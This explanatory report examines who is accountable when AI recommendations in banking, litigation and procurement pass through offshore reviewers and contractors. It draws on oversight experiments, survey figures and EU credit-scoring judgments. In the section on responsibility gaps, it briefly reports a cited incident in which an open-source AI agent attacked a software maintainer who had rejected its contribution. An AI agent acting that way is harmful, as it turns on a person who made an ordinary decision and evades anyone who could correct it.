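# Who answers for AI decisions split between models, offshore reviewers and contractors in finance, law and procurement

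## How AI decisions are split between a model, a reviewer and a contractor

Banks, law firms and purchasing departments now make many decisions through decision chains, in which each case passes through recommendation, review, decision and execution. An AI system recommends an outcome, a person reviews the recommendation, and someone else carries out the decision. The reviewer often works in another country or for another company, and a contractor or a second piece of software may handle the last step. When the outcome is wrong, somebody has to explain it, correct it and perhaps pay for it. Scholars and regulators disagree about how well existing law identifies who that should be.

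Suppose a small importer tells its bank to send £8,000 to a new supplier. The bank's monitoring software flags the payment because the payee is new and the sum is larger than usual. It sends the details to a model that the bank rents from a vendor, and the model returns a risk score of 91 out of 100. The bank has set its system to propose a block for any score above 85. An analyst in another country sees the score and a few lines of account history, and confirms the block. A contractor's operations team then stops the payment and restricts the account. The payment was legitimate, but the supplier cancels the order, and the importer calls the bank to ask who decided to block it.

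Everyone involved can fairly point to someone else. The vendor sold a score but took no action on the account. The bank's risk department chose the threshold of 85 but never reviewed this importer. The analyst followed the procedure for high scores, and the operations team carried out an instruction.

### The stages of a decision chain

One way to answer the importer's question is to divide the process into stages and apply a different test to each. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) uses four stages: prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. A prediction is an estimate, here the score of 91, and whoever owns or deploys the model answers for its accuracy, including for different groups of people. A recommendation turns the estimate into a proposed outcome, here "block this payment". It must rest on data the firm may lawfully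 use, instructions from a legitimate source and documents that support the proposal. A decision is made when someone adopts the recommendation. The test is whether the analyst weighed the case rather than reacting by reflex, and whether she could in fact have refused. Execution puts the decision into effect. The operations team needs authority to restrict this account, and someone must be able to undo the restriction.

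The same book shows why this division is useful with a simulated log from an imaginary loan-servicing agent, an AI system that carries out a task of many steps by itself. The agent guessed each borrower's sex from the name and was right 85 per cent of the time. It mislabelled 902 of 6,000 accounts, and 314 of those drew an adverse action. At equal repayment risk, accounts that the agent took to be women's drew adverse actions 6.0 percentage points more often than the others. The simulation was built to contain this defect, so its results are not evidence about real lenders. Its risk figures were sound, and the fault lay in the grounds for the recommendation. A reviewer who sees one proposal at a time has almost no chance of noticing a pattern that appears only across thousands of them.

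Stages can also merge. If the analyst confirms every score above 85 without looking further, the score is effectively the decision, which is roughly how the Court of Justice of the European Union treated credit scores in its SCHUFA judgment. Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that when a person adopts a recommendation without judgement, whoever is morally responsible for the recommendation is also responsible for the decision.

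### Captive centres, contractors and sub-contractors

Offshore review means that staff in another country check AI output. A firm can set up a captive centre, an office abroad that its own group owns. The firm's managers can then retrain the reviewers, read their case notes and change their targets directly. Alternatively, the firm can outsource the checking to another company, in which case it can demand what the contract provides and must negotiate for the rest. The contractor may in turn pass part of the work to a further company, which is called sub-outsourcing. The firm has no agreement with that last company and may not know its name.

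A reviewer's location doesn't determine who employs them. Offshore reviewers may work in a captive centre, which belongs to the same group as the bank, and an outside contractor may work near the bank's head office. An importer with a blocked payment cannot tell which arrangement the bank uses, but it determines how quickly anyone at the bank can find out what the analyst saw.

"Answering" for the blocked payment can also mean two things. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences, such as a regulator, a court or a manager. Liability is the legal duty to pay or to bear a penalty, and it may fall on someone who made no mistake. The bank might compensate the importer and then recover the money from its contractor without anyone having to explain the 91. The analyst might have to justify herself to a supervisor but owe no money. Much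 of the disagreement described below comes from people using one of these words when they mean the other.

### What travels along the chain in finance, law and procurement

In finance, the model, reviewer and contractor usually pass along a number with a short file attached, such as a credit score, a fraud probability or an alert about possible money laundering. Overestimating the risk can lead a bank to refuse a loan to a sound applicant or freeze an honest customer's account, while underestimating it can let through a fraud that harms the public at large or someone with no connection to the bank.

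In a lawsuit, each side generally has to give the other relevant documents but may withhold privileged ones, chiefly confidential exchanges with its own lawyers. Software sorts the documents, reviewers check a portion of its labels, and a contractor often prepares the final set. Errors harm the client when a privileged letter is released, and the opponent and the court when a relevant one is wrongly withheld. Research memos and draft filings also pass from one lawyer to the next, and an invented citation can get past several readers who each assume that an earlier one checked it.

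In procurement, software may compare bids or propose a price, an employee approves the result, and another system places the order. A supplier may lose business because of an error it never learns about, and the purchasing organization may be bound to a bad contract. In government, errors can also affect taxpayers and people who depend on a service whose contract an agency has cancelled.

### How common these chains are

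The best counts come from Britain, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, survey the industry every two years. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) is dated but gives a baseline. It found that 75% of firms used AI and that outside companies had supplied a third of all uses, up from 17% in 2022. Of all uses, 55% involved some automated decision-making and only 2% were fully autonomous, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*.

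Its successor, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), puts the third-party share at 39% of all AI systems. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the share rose more steeply among systems that firms rate as highly material, from 35% in 2024 to 53%. Some 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of the systems they built themselves, but only 24% claimed it of those they bought. For the bought systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contract terms. Asked about governance difficulties, 54% of firms cited applying their usual model checks to vendor-supplied models.

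These percentages count every system equally, whether it is an outside model that scores every payment at a large bank or a tool three people use. Highly material systems made up only about 7% of the total, and the ten firms with the most systems accounted for 43%. The sample was also small, with about 100 firms completing the questionnaire and reporting on themselves, according to 凤凰网's *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times. It adds that 80% of firms had deployed AI agents, while 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. The 2% figure from 2024 was a share of uses rather than firms, so the two do not show a trend. Still, both suggest that nearly all of these firms keep a person involved, at least formally.

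Where the reviewer works is much harder to establish. The British figures classify systems by who supplied the technology and omit the reviewers' location and employer. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) provides indirect evidence that four of the five most common uses of AI in finance are back-office functions, led by process automation (79% of respondents). Banks have long sent back-office work to offshore centres, so AI use and offshore work probably overlap heavily, but this is an inference and the evidence doesn't support a percentage. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the documentation of who supplies whom in AI as relatively underdeveloped, even for the technology itself. The finance figures can't be applied to law firms or purchasing departments, which have different vendors and no comparable regulator surveying them.

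### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

The difficulty in the importer's case is older than AI. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named it the problem of many hands in 1980, when he wrote about public officials. When many people each contribute a little to an outcome, a citizen who looks for the responsible person finds nobody who did enough to deserve the blame. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing and added three more barriers to accountability. People treat bugs as unavoidable, they blame whatever is convenient, and companies claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisited all four barriers for machine learning and concluded that it presents new challenges for accountability.

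Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argued that an outsider could once hold the organisation that produced a system to account as a single unit, but that much software now runs as a service, with several companies each keeping control of their own component while data flows between them. An algorithmic supply chain is the set of companies that together produce, deploy and run an AI system in this way. A decision chain follows one case, but both involve the model. The score of 91 may depend on a cloud provider, a seller of data about payees and a firm whose workers labelled the training examples.

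Each company in such a chain knows its direct partners and perhaps their partners, but little about the companies beyond them. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the accountability horizon. The vendor does not know how the bank uses the score and the bank does not know how the vendor trained the model, so neither can properly assess the combined risk. A fault at the vendor passes to every customer, and customers may notice only when results start to look odd. A large provider also has more bargaining power, because it needs any one customer far less than the customer needs it. It can therefore refuse to negotiate its terms.

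The paper also describes companies that send work abroad to take advantage of weaker labour or privacy law. Its examples concern the making of AI systems, especially data labelling. The same incentive could plausibly draw review work offshore, but the paper offers no evidence on that, and its argument is conceptual throughout. It also accepts that a single organisation will sometimes be the right one to hold to account, but argues that identifying it has become harder.

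If responsibility is spread this thinly, blame may still fall on someone, most likely the last person to handle the case. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called that person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Darapaneni and colleagues apply the term to a reviewer who approves hundreds of an agent's proposals a day and is held responsible when the system fails, though she lacks the authority and information to prevent the failure. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes it easy to get the reviewer's approval and to blame her for it later.

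*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) provides some direct evidence from interviews with 16 American workers about the AI systems in their jobs. Five worked in banking, where automated underwriting approved or refused loans and staff passed on the result. "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer," said one banker, though the system had made the decision. A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar situations, one approved and one refused, and could only apologise to the second. Branch managers thought bankruptcies caused by medical bills or natural disasters deserved an exception, but the system gave them little means to register such cases. The banking sample is small, and all five worked directly with customers rather than in an offshore review centre. They had to explain the system's decisions, which is a lighter burden than the blame Elish had in mind, and nobody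 in these accounts lost a job over the system's refusals.

### Whether a responsibility gap exists

One short reply is that the bank decided. The importer has a contract with the bank and with nobody else in the chain. Wraight notes that British regulated firms remain responsible for due diligence and risk management when they rely on outside suppliers, and data protection law works in a similar way. Darapaneni and colleagues read European and Indian law as holding the firm in charge of the processing accountable, however many reviewers approved the outcome. They also treat a reviewer's hasty approvals as evidence that the firm designed its oversight badly. On this view, how the bank divides the work is its internal affair. They concede that no court has yet apportioned responsibility between the firm behind an agent and the person who reviewed the agent's proposals.

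Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, accept much of the reply. Where an AI system only advises and a human makes the final decision, they leave it to the firm to use training and procedures to prevent rubber-stamping. They have doubts about systems that act by themselves, because a firm's legal responsibility for an agent or a machine depends on which risks it could foresee and what precautions it took. A bank may fail to foresee a risk because the vendor kept it confidential, because the vendor did not know of it either, or because it arose only when two companies' systems began to work together. They quote the FCA's Mills Review on "a potential gap" between what AI-mediated decisions do and the regulator's ability to identify a responsible party. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible and add duties for the companies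 behind it.

Who bears the loss depends partly on the liability rule. If the importer must prove that the bank was careless, the importer can be left with the loss from an unforeseeable error. Under strict liability, the bank would pay for that error whether or not it was at fault. According to a review of the Cobbe paper in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, the problem of many hands has already led to arguments for strict liability and for enterprise liability, which places the cost on the business as a whole.

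Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) take the most pessimistic position in *No One to Blame*. They argue that in some arrangements no actor could both justify the conduct and bear the consequences, and that no amount of effort will help until the arrangement changes. They drew on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals to derive 20 conditions under which this happens, and found 17 of them in OpenClaw, an open-source agent. In the incident they examined, an OpenClaw agent attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution, and nobody could identify the person running it. This is a convincing example of a gap, but it applies poorly to the importer, who knows exactly which bank to contact. Because the bank is a licensed firm with an address and capital, the worst of the conditions don't arise.

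The two camps disagree less than they seem to, at least about banks. The no-gap view is strong on liability, since a named firm can usually be made to pay, but weak on accountability, since a firm that knows its vendor's model mainly through the vendor's assurances cannot explain much about a score of 91. The British survey figures are evidence of this weakness, but they do not establish that any customer has gone without a remedy because of it.

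Studying actual disputes would help more than further definitions in deciding between the views. If there is no gap, we would expect the importer to be able to complain to the bank, have the payment released and recover its loss without proving whether the score, the threshold or the analyst was at fault. We would also expect the bank to then press whoever erred until the error stops. If there is a gap, we would expect claims to fail when the customer has to prove foreseeability, reviewers to be disciplined rather than the people who chose the model, and the same error to recur. Ombudsman rulings, enforcement notices, court judgments and staff disciplinary records would show which pattern is more common.

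A regulator could also run a cheaper test by sampling wrongly blocked payments and asking the bank to show, for each one, what the model returned, what the analyst saw, who could have overruled the analyst and what changed afterwards. Some of those payments will have been handled entirely within the bank, and others will have passed through an outside model and a contractor. If splitting a decision this way leaves no gap in accountability, the bank's answers should be equally complete for both groups.

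## What offshore human review catches and misses

To catch the mistake, the analyst who confirmed the importer's block needed to see enough of the file, have time to read it and be able to refuse the recommendation without losing pay or missing a target. She also needed someone to ask when a case puzzled her. Researchers have tested some of these conditions in controlled experiments, and the results vary so much that a human check is only weak evidence that a decision is right.

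### How many errors survive review

Review removes some errors and adds others. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *s* the share of its outputs that someone reviews, *d* the chance that a reviewer catches an error, and *f* the chance that a reviewer wrongly changes a correct output. A wrong output stays wrong unless someone both reviews it and catches the error, which happens with probability *sd*. A correct output becomes wrong if someone reviews it and changes it, which happens with probability *sf*. The residual error, meaning the share of mistakes that remain after review, is therefore:

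*e*(1 − *sd*) + (1 − *e*)*sf*

The formula counts every caught error as corrected. It also assumes that the reviewed items are typical, which is untrue when a firm sends reviewers only its doubtful cases.

Suppose a bank's model assesses 10,000 payments and gets 400 wrong. A reviewer who checks them all, catches half the errors and never makes a correct output wrong leaves 200 mistakes. A second reviewer who works independently and also catches half leaves 100. But two reviewers who learned from the same manual and look at the same screen will tend to miss the same things. If the second catches only a fifth of what the first missed, 160 mistakes remain, and the bank has paid for a second full review that removed only 40 errors. If the bank uses one reviewer and checks only a tenth of the payments, 380 remain.

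Wrong changes add up quickly because correct outputs far outnumber wrong ones. A reviewer who spoils 1% of the correct outputs creates 96 new mistakes, so the single full review leaves 296 errors instead of 200. Review reduces the total only if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. At a 4% error rate, the reviewer must be more than 24 times as likely to change a wrong output as a correct one. At a 1% error rate, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely. This condition doesn't depend on the share of outputs reviewed, so having a reviewer who falls short of the ratio check more cases adds errors overall.

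A simple count also treats all mistakes alike, though a bank may reasonably accept several needless delays to stop one large fraud.

The catch rate can fall as the model improves. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a paper on gender bias in recruiting, describes an earlier study in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when both used the better AI. The earlier study called this "falling asleep at the wheel". If a bank's new model makes 300 errors instead of 400, but its reviewers relax and catch 30% of them instead of 50%, 210 errors get through, up from 200.

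### Experiments on automation bias

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured missed errors and wrong changes separately. They asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions and marked the value proposed for each as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the proposals, imitating mistakes that language models make, so they knew the right answers. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value.

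Workers caught 82% of slips such as two confused digits, and about 77% of values from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors they could identify only by applying the rules for a valid figure, even though those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. Wrong changes to correct values followed the same pattern. One proposed value was correct, but recognising this required knowing the difference between two accounting methods, and only 21% of workers handled it correctly.

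Beck and colleagues also varied the effort required and the pay. Half the workers had to enter the right value whenever they rejected the AI's. They made fewer corrections, so they missed more errors but also changed fewer correct values, and their overall accuracy was no worse. Half could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of a £1.95 fee, if they were in the most accurate tenth. The bonus made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was small or because the workers were already doing their best on a hard task. The workers' attitude to AI mattered more than the bonus, and those who liked AI let more of its errors through.

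The scored part of this test was short, at about 48 seconds a table, and more than half of its proposals were wrong. An analyst who is late in a shift and sees one error in every 25 cases may well be less alert than these workers were.

A trial in law produced more encouraging results. When a debtor doesn't respond to a lawsuit, an American court can rule for the creditor by default, but staff must first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that checks each requirement and cites the passages it relied on. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review real debt cases with or without it. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. They caught most of its wrong recommendations but accepted some.

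Students alone correctly judged whether the creditor had sued in time in 78% of reviews, the assistant alone in 87% and the two together in 88%. The two together beat the assistant alone on six of seven requirements, though Worledge and colleagues did not show that this advantage was statistically significant. The case for adding a person to this system therefore depends on small gains in accuracy.

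The trial also shows how wrong changes can outnumber missed errors when few cases contain serious defects. Only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved a defect serious enough to defeat the claim. Based on the published rates, unaided students missed about three of these and wrongly rejected roughly 35 sound claims, while students with the assistant missed two and wrongly rejected about 17. The students were judging the creditor's papers rather than the AI, but the same calculation applies to reviews of AI decisions.

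Banking and recruitment professionals behaved differently from Beck's online workers. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a 2023 experiment with 1,411 of these professionals in Italy and Germany. The bankers chose one applicant from each pair for a small loan and earned more if that applicant repaid more. The recruiters hired people for an arithmetic test on similar terms. Some participants worked alone, while others had recommendations from an AI that used gender and nationality or from one that ignored both.

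Participants did not follow either AI very often, and they followed both at the same rate. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and report seeing no automation bias. The AI that used gender still influenced decisions. Professionals working alone slightly favoured women, but those who had its recommendations favoured men.

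Overriding a model can also harm a customer. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a lender who sees a model's uncertain prediction that an applicant is low risk and refuses the loan anyway. The paper treats this as its most troubling scenario for discrimination because the human reviewer introduces the harm.

Experiments disagree about automation bias partly because they use different types of participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that matched their real jobs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also reports that the size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and the reviewer's accountability.

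Judges, who have more status and independence than most reviewers, also depart from recommendations. *Man and machine* (2026) reports that judges in one experiment followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and that another study found a subset of judges who outperformed the algorithm. *Unequal Uncertainty* points out that nobody yet knows how to identify such people in advance. Reliance can also change over time. Darapaneni and colleagues cite a study of Kentucky judges who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their old habits, a change that a short experiment would miss.

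An offshore analyst could resemble either group. A specialist in a captive centre who has handled the same kind of alert for years is like the experts. A contractor's employee who applies another company's rules under time pressure is more like the online workers. Beck's catch rates are therefore a reasonable warning about using contractors this way, though they don't measure it.

### Time, targets and the cost of disagreeing

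Trained staff can miss serious defects under time pressure, as happened at the Los Angeles court that worked with Worledge and colleagues. Its attorneys have about four minutes per debt case to check more than a dozen requirements against files that average 55 pages, which is less than five seconds a page. The students had up to ten minutes and a checklist. In a random sample of 92 requests, all of which had gone through human review, the researchers found six with defects that should have prevented judgment. The court had rejected none of the six, though the sample is small.

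A volume target can discourage reviewers from disagreeing with a model even when nobody forbids it. Suppose an offshore analyst must clear 120 cases in an eight-hour shift. Approving a case takes four minutes, but overriding takes twelve, because she must write down her reasons and wait for a supervisor. At a 4% error rate, she will meet about five errors. If she overrides all five, she ends the shift ten cases short, and a manager who looks only at volume will rank her below a colleague who approved everything. The figures are invented, but Beck's experiment supports the mechanism, since people corrected less when correcting took more work.

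Beck's small bonus for accuracy did not work, which suggests that money won't help a reviewer who lacks the knowledge or documents to recognise an error. Pay may still matter offshore, where someone who misses a target could lose a month's bonus or a job.

The information on the reviewer's screen may be easier to change. Worledge and colleagues cite research in which explanations of a model's reasoning made people more likely to accept its mistakes, while explanations that let them check the evidence reduced that tendency. Their assistant therefore links each recommendation to the page it came from. The importer's analyst could compare the score with the bank's threshold, but she had no invoice or supplier record to check it against.

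The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, addresses human oversight in its proposed guidance. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) defines meaningful oversight as people having enough "ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". It recommends performance measures that reward the quality of reviewers' decisions, and advises firms to study overrides to improve both the model and the review. Darapaneni and colleagues likewise treat oversight as a problem of organisational design first and screen design second.

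Reviewers also need to learn how their cases turned out. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants, who complained that they rarely found out whether a decision had been right and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. A contractor's employee must satisfy both an employer and a client, so she is probably even less free to object, though none of the interviewees was in that position.

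### What distance itself changes

None of these experiments compared reviewers in different locations doing the same work. Claims about offshore review therefore combine evidence about working conditions with assumptions about how location affects review.

Language is the simplest example, since a reviewer might misread slang in a customer's message or an abbreviation in a payment reference. But many offshore reviewers are fluent in the customer's language, and a domestic reviewer can misunderstand an unfamiliar trade's jargon as easily. There is somewhat better indirect evidence that local knowledge matters, because Beck's workers found errors that required background understanding by far the hardest to catch. However, those workers all lived in the United States, and they lacked knowledge of emissions accounting. Training might close such a gap wherever the reviewer works. Teaching an analyst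 abroad that a particular town's builders always pay their suppliers on a Friday would be harder.

A more concrete concern is that offshore reviewers may not have access to the files they need. A Bank of England (2026) summary of three roundtables with regulated firms records complaints that rules on where data must stay could prevent firms from using AI systems across borders. The same rules could lead a bank to send an offshore analyst a score without the documents behind it. She would then lack the access to underlying documents that made the court assistant's recommendations easy to check. How often banks restrict files this way is unknown, and a secure remote connection may solve the problem where the law allows one.

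Reviewers' bargaining power depends on who employs them at least as much as on how far away they are. An analyst in a captive centre may be able to persuade the group's risk team that a threshold is too low. A contractor's analyst has to go through her own managers, who may hesitate to tell a client that its system is faulty. Morgan Lewis' *The Impact of the Evolution of AI on Offshoring and Outsourcing* summarises a London dinner at which technology suppliers and large businesses discussed these arrangements. It reports that "location matters less" and that customers now buy outcomes rather than headcount. This is the opinion of people who buy and sell outsourcing, and the post offers no data on review quality. But if a bank buys a quantity of cleared cases, the contractor decides how many minutes each case gets, and the bank may never learn how many.

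A bank could separate these effects cheaply by planting known errors in a set of cases and giving the same set to reviewers at home and abroad, with identical screens, time limits and pay. Any remaining difference in the share of errors each group caught would be much better evidence about how distance affects review than anything now available.

Distance can also hide whether a person was involved at all. Nate was an e-commerce company whose founder said its app used AI to make purchases for shoppers. US prosecutors alleged in 2025 that contractors abroad had made purchases that the company presented as automated. Its former chief executive, Albert Saniger, pleaded not guilty in December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). Public reports showed no verdict by early December 2026.

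If the allegations are true, Nate's contractors were making purchases rather than reviewing them, and the company presented their work as a machine's. That would be the reverse of rubber-stamping, in which a firm presents a machine's output as human judgement. In either case, customers and investors can't estimate errors because they don't know whether a person or a machine did the work.

### The dispute over requiring a human reviewer

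European law relies heavily on human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing, and Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, part of the reasoning is that people may not know that an automated system is making decisions about them, which gives an advantage to those who design and control it (EDPS, 2025).

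The best argument for human review is that a reviewer can consider facts the model never had. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. A borrower's income may have fallen only because she is on parental leave, or an importer may have a signed contract with its new supplier. A reviewer who can see the file and has the authority to change the outcome can take such facts into account the same day. Even a mediocre reviewer may be worth having, since one who catches half of 400 errors and spoils few correct outputs reduces the number of customers who get a wrong decision by nearly 200.

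Some financial officials now doubt that firms can rely so heavily on human review. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reported that Bank of England and FSB executives thought it more important to retain overall accountability. The next month, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England told central bankers at Sintra that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an AI agent "is unlikely to be realistic" (*Agents of change*, Breeden 2026). She was discussing agents that trade and make payments at high speed, so her remark doesn't directly concern an analyst reviewing one blocked transfer. At the Bank's roundtables, several firms also argued for more testing, monitoring and limits on what systems can do, though they would save money if regulators expected less manual review.

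The officials' position is strongest where volumes are high and errors are systematic. Halving the model's error rate through better testing leaves the same 200 mistakes as a reviewer who catches half of them, without the risk of the reviewer spoiling correct outputs. Testing can also detect biases that are invisible in any single case. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the lending and hiring experiment for the European Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. But Darapaneni and colleagues observe that supervising only the whole system detects harm to individuals late. The importer could lose the supplier long before a monthly report showed that the bank was blocking too many payments.

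The FSB's consultation, which is not binding, recommends human oversight and offers several forms of it. A person might approve every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim, or intervene only when the system is unsure. Customers might have a right to appeal, and staff might be able to shut the system down. Firms and individuals would remain accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring, and the consultation advises firms to investigate reviewers who approve everything.

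The evidence supports the officials on routine approvals and the lawmakers on decisions that go against someone. Checking millions of ordinary payments one by one would exhaust reviewers and catch little. Blocked payments are far fewer, and the customer usually has a strong reason to supply the missing fact. A bank can spend more than four minutes on each, and an analyst abroad can handle them if she has the invoice, a way to reach the customer and the authority to release the money.

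## Credit decisions that rest on an outside score

An analyst at least saw the importer's blocked payment, but a lender may turn down a loan without any analyst seeing the application. A credit bureau supplies the data, a vendor's model turns them into a score, and software compares the score with a cutoff the lender chose months earlier. Credit law is older and more detailed than the law on most other decision chains, and courts have begun to rule on which of these companies makes the decision.

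### One application, from bureau to collector

Suppose a nurse applies to an online lender for €9,000 to buy a car. The lender asks a credit bureau, a company that collects payment histories, for her file. The file lists a €240 phone bill that a collection agency reported as unpaid. She paid it two years ago, but the agency never corrected the entry.

The lender sends the applicant's file, along with her income and address history, to a model it rents from a vendor. The model scores her 70 out of 100. The lender approves nobody below 75, so its software refuses her within seconds. A contractor's operations team handles exceptions, such as an unreadable payslip or a score between 75 and 80, but her case isn't one, so nobody opens the file. Another program picks a reason from a list and sends the refusal letter.

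If she had got the loan and then missed several instalments, the lender might have passed the debt to a collection agency. The agency's reports to the bureau would have affected her next application, just as the phone bill affected this one. Regulation B, the US federal rule against discrimination in lending, counts "collection procedures" as part of a credit transaction, according to the copy that Lexaris publishes.

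Without the false entry, the nurse would have scored 78. The bureau passed on the error, the vendor's model took eight points off for it, and the lender refused the application because the lower score fell below its cut-off.

### How a cut-off decides

A lender can work out its cut-off from what it stands to earn and lose. Let *m* be the profit on a loan that the borrower repays, *L* the loss on one that she does not, and *p* the probability of default. The lender expects to make:

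(1 − *p*)*m* − *pL*

This is zero when *p* = *m*/(*m* + *L*). If the lender earns €900 on a repaid loan and loses €5,100 on a default, it breaks even at a default rate of 15%. Past loans show that about 15% of borrowers with 75 points default, so the lender sets its cut-off there. At 70 points the rate is 18%, and the lender expects to lose €180 on the nurse's loan. At 78 points it is 13%, and the lender would expect to gain €120.

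The model supplies only *p*, and the lender's staff supply the other two figures. Changing those figures can turn approvals into refusals without any change to the model. If higher funding costs cut the profit on a repaid loan to €600, the break-even rate falls to about 10.5%, and the lender should refuse the nurse even with a clean file. Whoever approves the new cut-off therefore decides thousands of cases without reviewing them individually.

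The fact that people chose the number is a poor argument that the lender's refusal of the nurse was not fully automatic. Those people considered a whole portfolio of loans and knew nothing about her, so nobody could have noticed that she had paid the phone bill.

### The SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits solely automated decisions only if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union settled how this applies when one company calculates a score and another acts on it.

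A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and erase some of the entries. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only sent information to its customers, who made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

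The answer depended on three conditions: there had to be a decision, it had to rest solely on automated processing, and it had to affect the person significantly. The Court of Justice read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The third condition depended on what lenders did with the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", so the Court of Justice held that the score played a determining role and that producing it was a decision.

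The Court of Justice of the European Union also reasoned that if only the lender's act counted as the decision, a borrower could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which would merely have prepared that decision. The lender might owe her one but generally could not provide it, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court called this a gap in legal protection and closed it by placing the duty to explain on SCHUFA, which had that knowledge.

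Article 22 amounts to a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains. A bureau whose scores fall under it needs one of three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided the second exception, because the relevant statute regulated the use of scores but not their production.

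The court set no percentage for "draws strongly". A bank that approves two in every hundred applicants with low scores probably meets the test, and one that approves forty probably doesn't, but the cases in between are unsettled. The obvious evidence is how often a bank overrides the score, and only the bank has that figure. The same score could therefore count as a decision at one bank and only as information at another, and the credit bureau may not know which. Adding an offshore team that confirms nearly every refusal would not take the score outside the test.

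The nurse's case also involves a longer chain of companies than the one in the judgment. Her lender's software refuses everyone who scores below 75, so Article 22 applies to the lender directly. The vendor's position depends on whether it is a "controller" under the GDPR, meaning that it decides for itself how and why to process her data, or only follows the lender's instructions. The bureau can argue that its file was only one input to someone else's score. SCHUFA gives her a strong claim against a bureau if its own score determines the outcome, but a weaker one if it only supplies raw data.

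### What a company must explain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. The information Dun & Bradstreet then gave her indicated that her credit standing was very good. The company also told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", which did little to explain the refusal.

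An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she needed the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also thought she should get a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

The Court of Justice of the European Union recognised a genuine right to an explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step does not satisfy this duty, because most people could not follow either. The company also cannot excuse itself by saying that its system is too complicated. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed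 the result.

For the nurse, such an explanation would be that without the unpaid phone bill she would have scored 78 and the lender would have approved the loan. To produce it, someone has to run the vendor's model again with the entry removed and compare the result with the lender's cut-off. The bureau can't do that, and the lender can do it only if the vendor cooperates.

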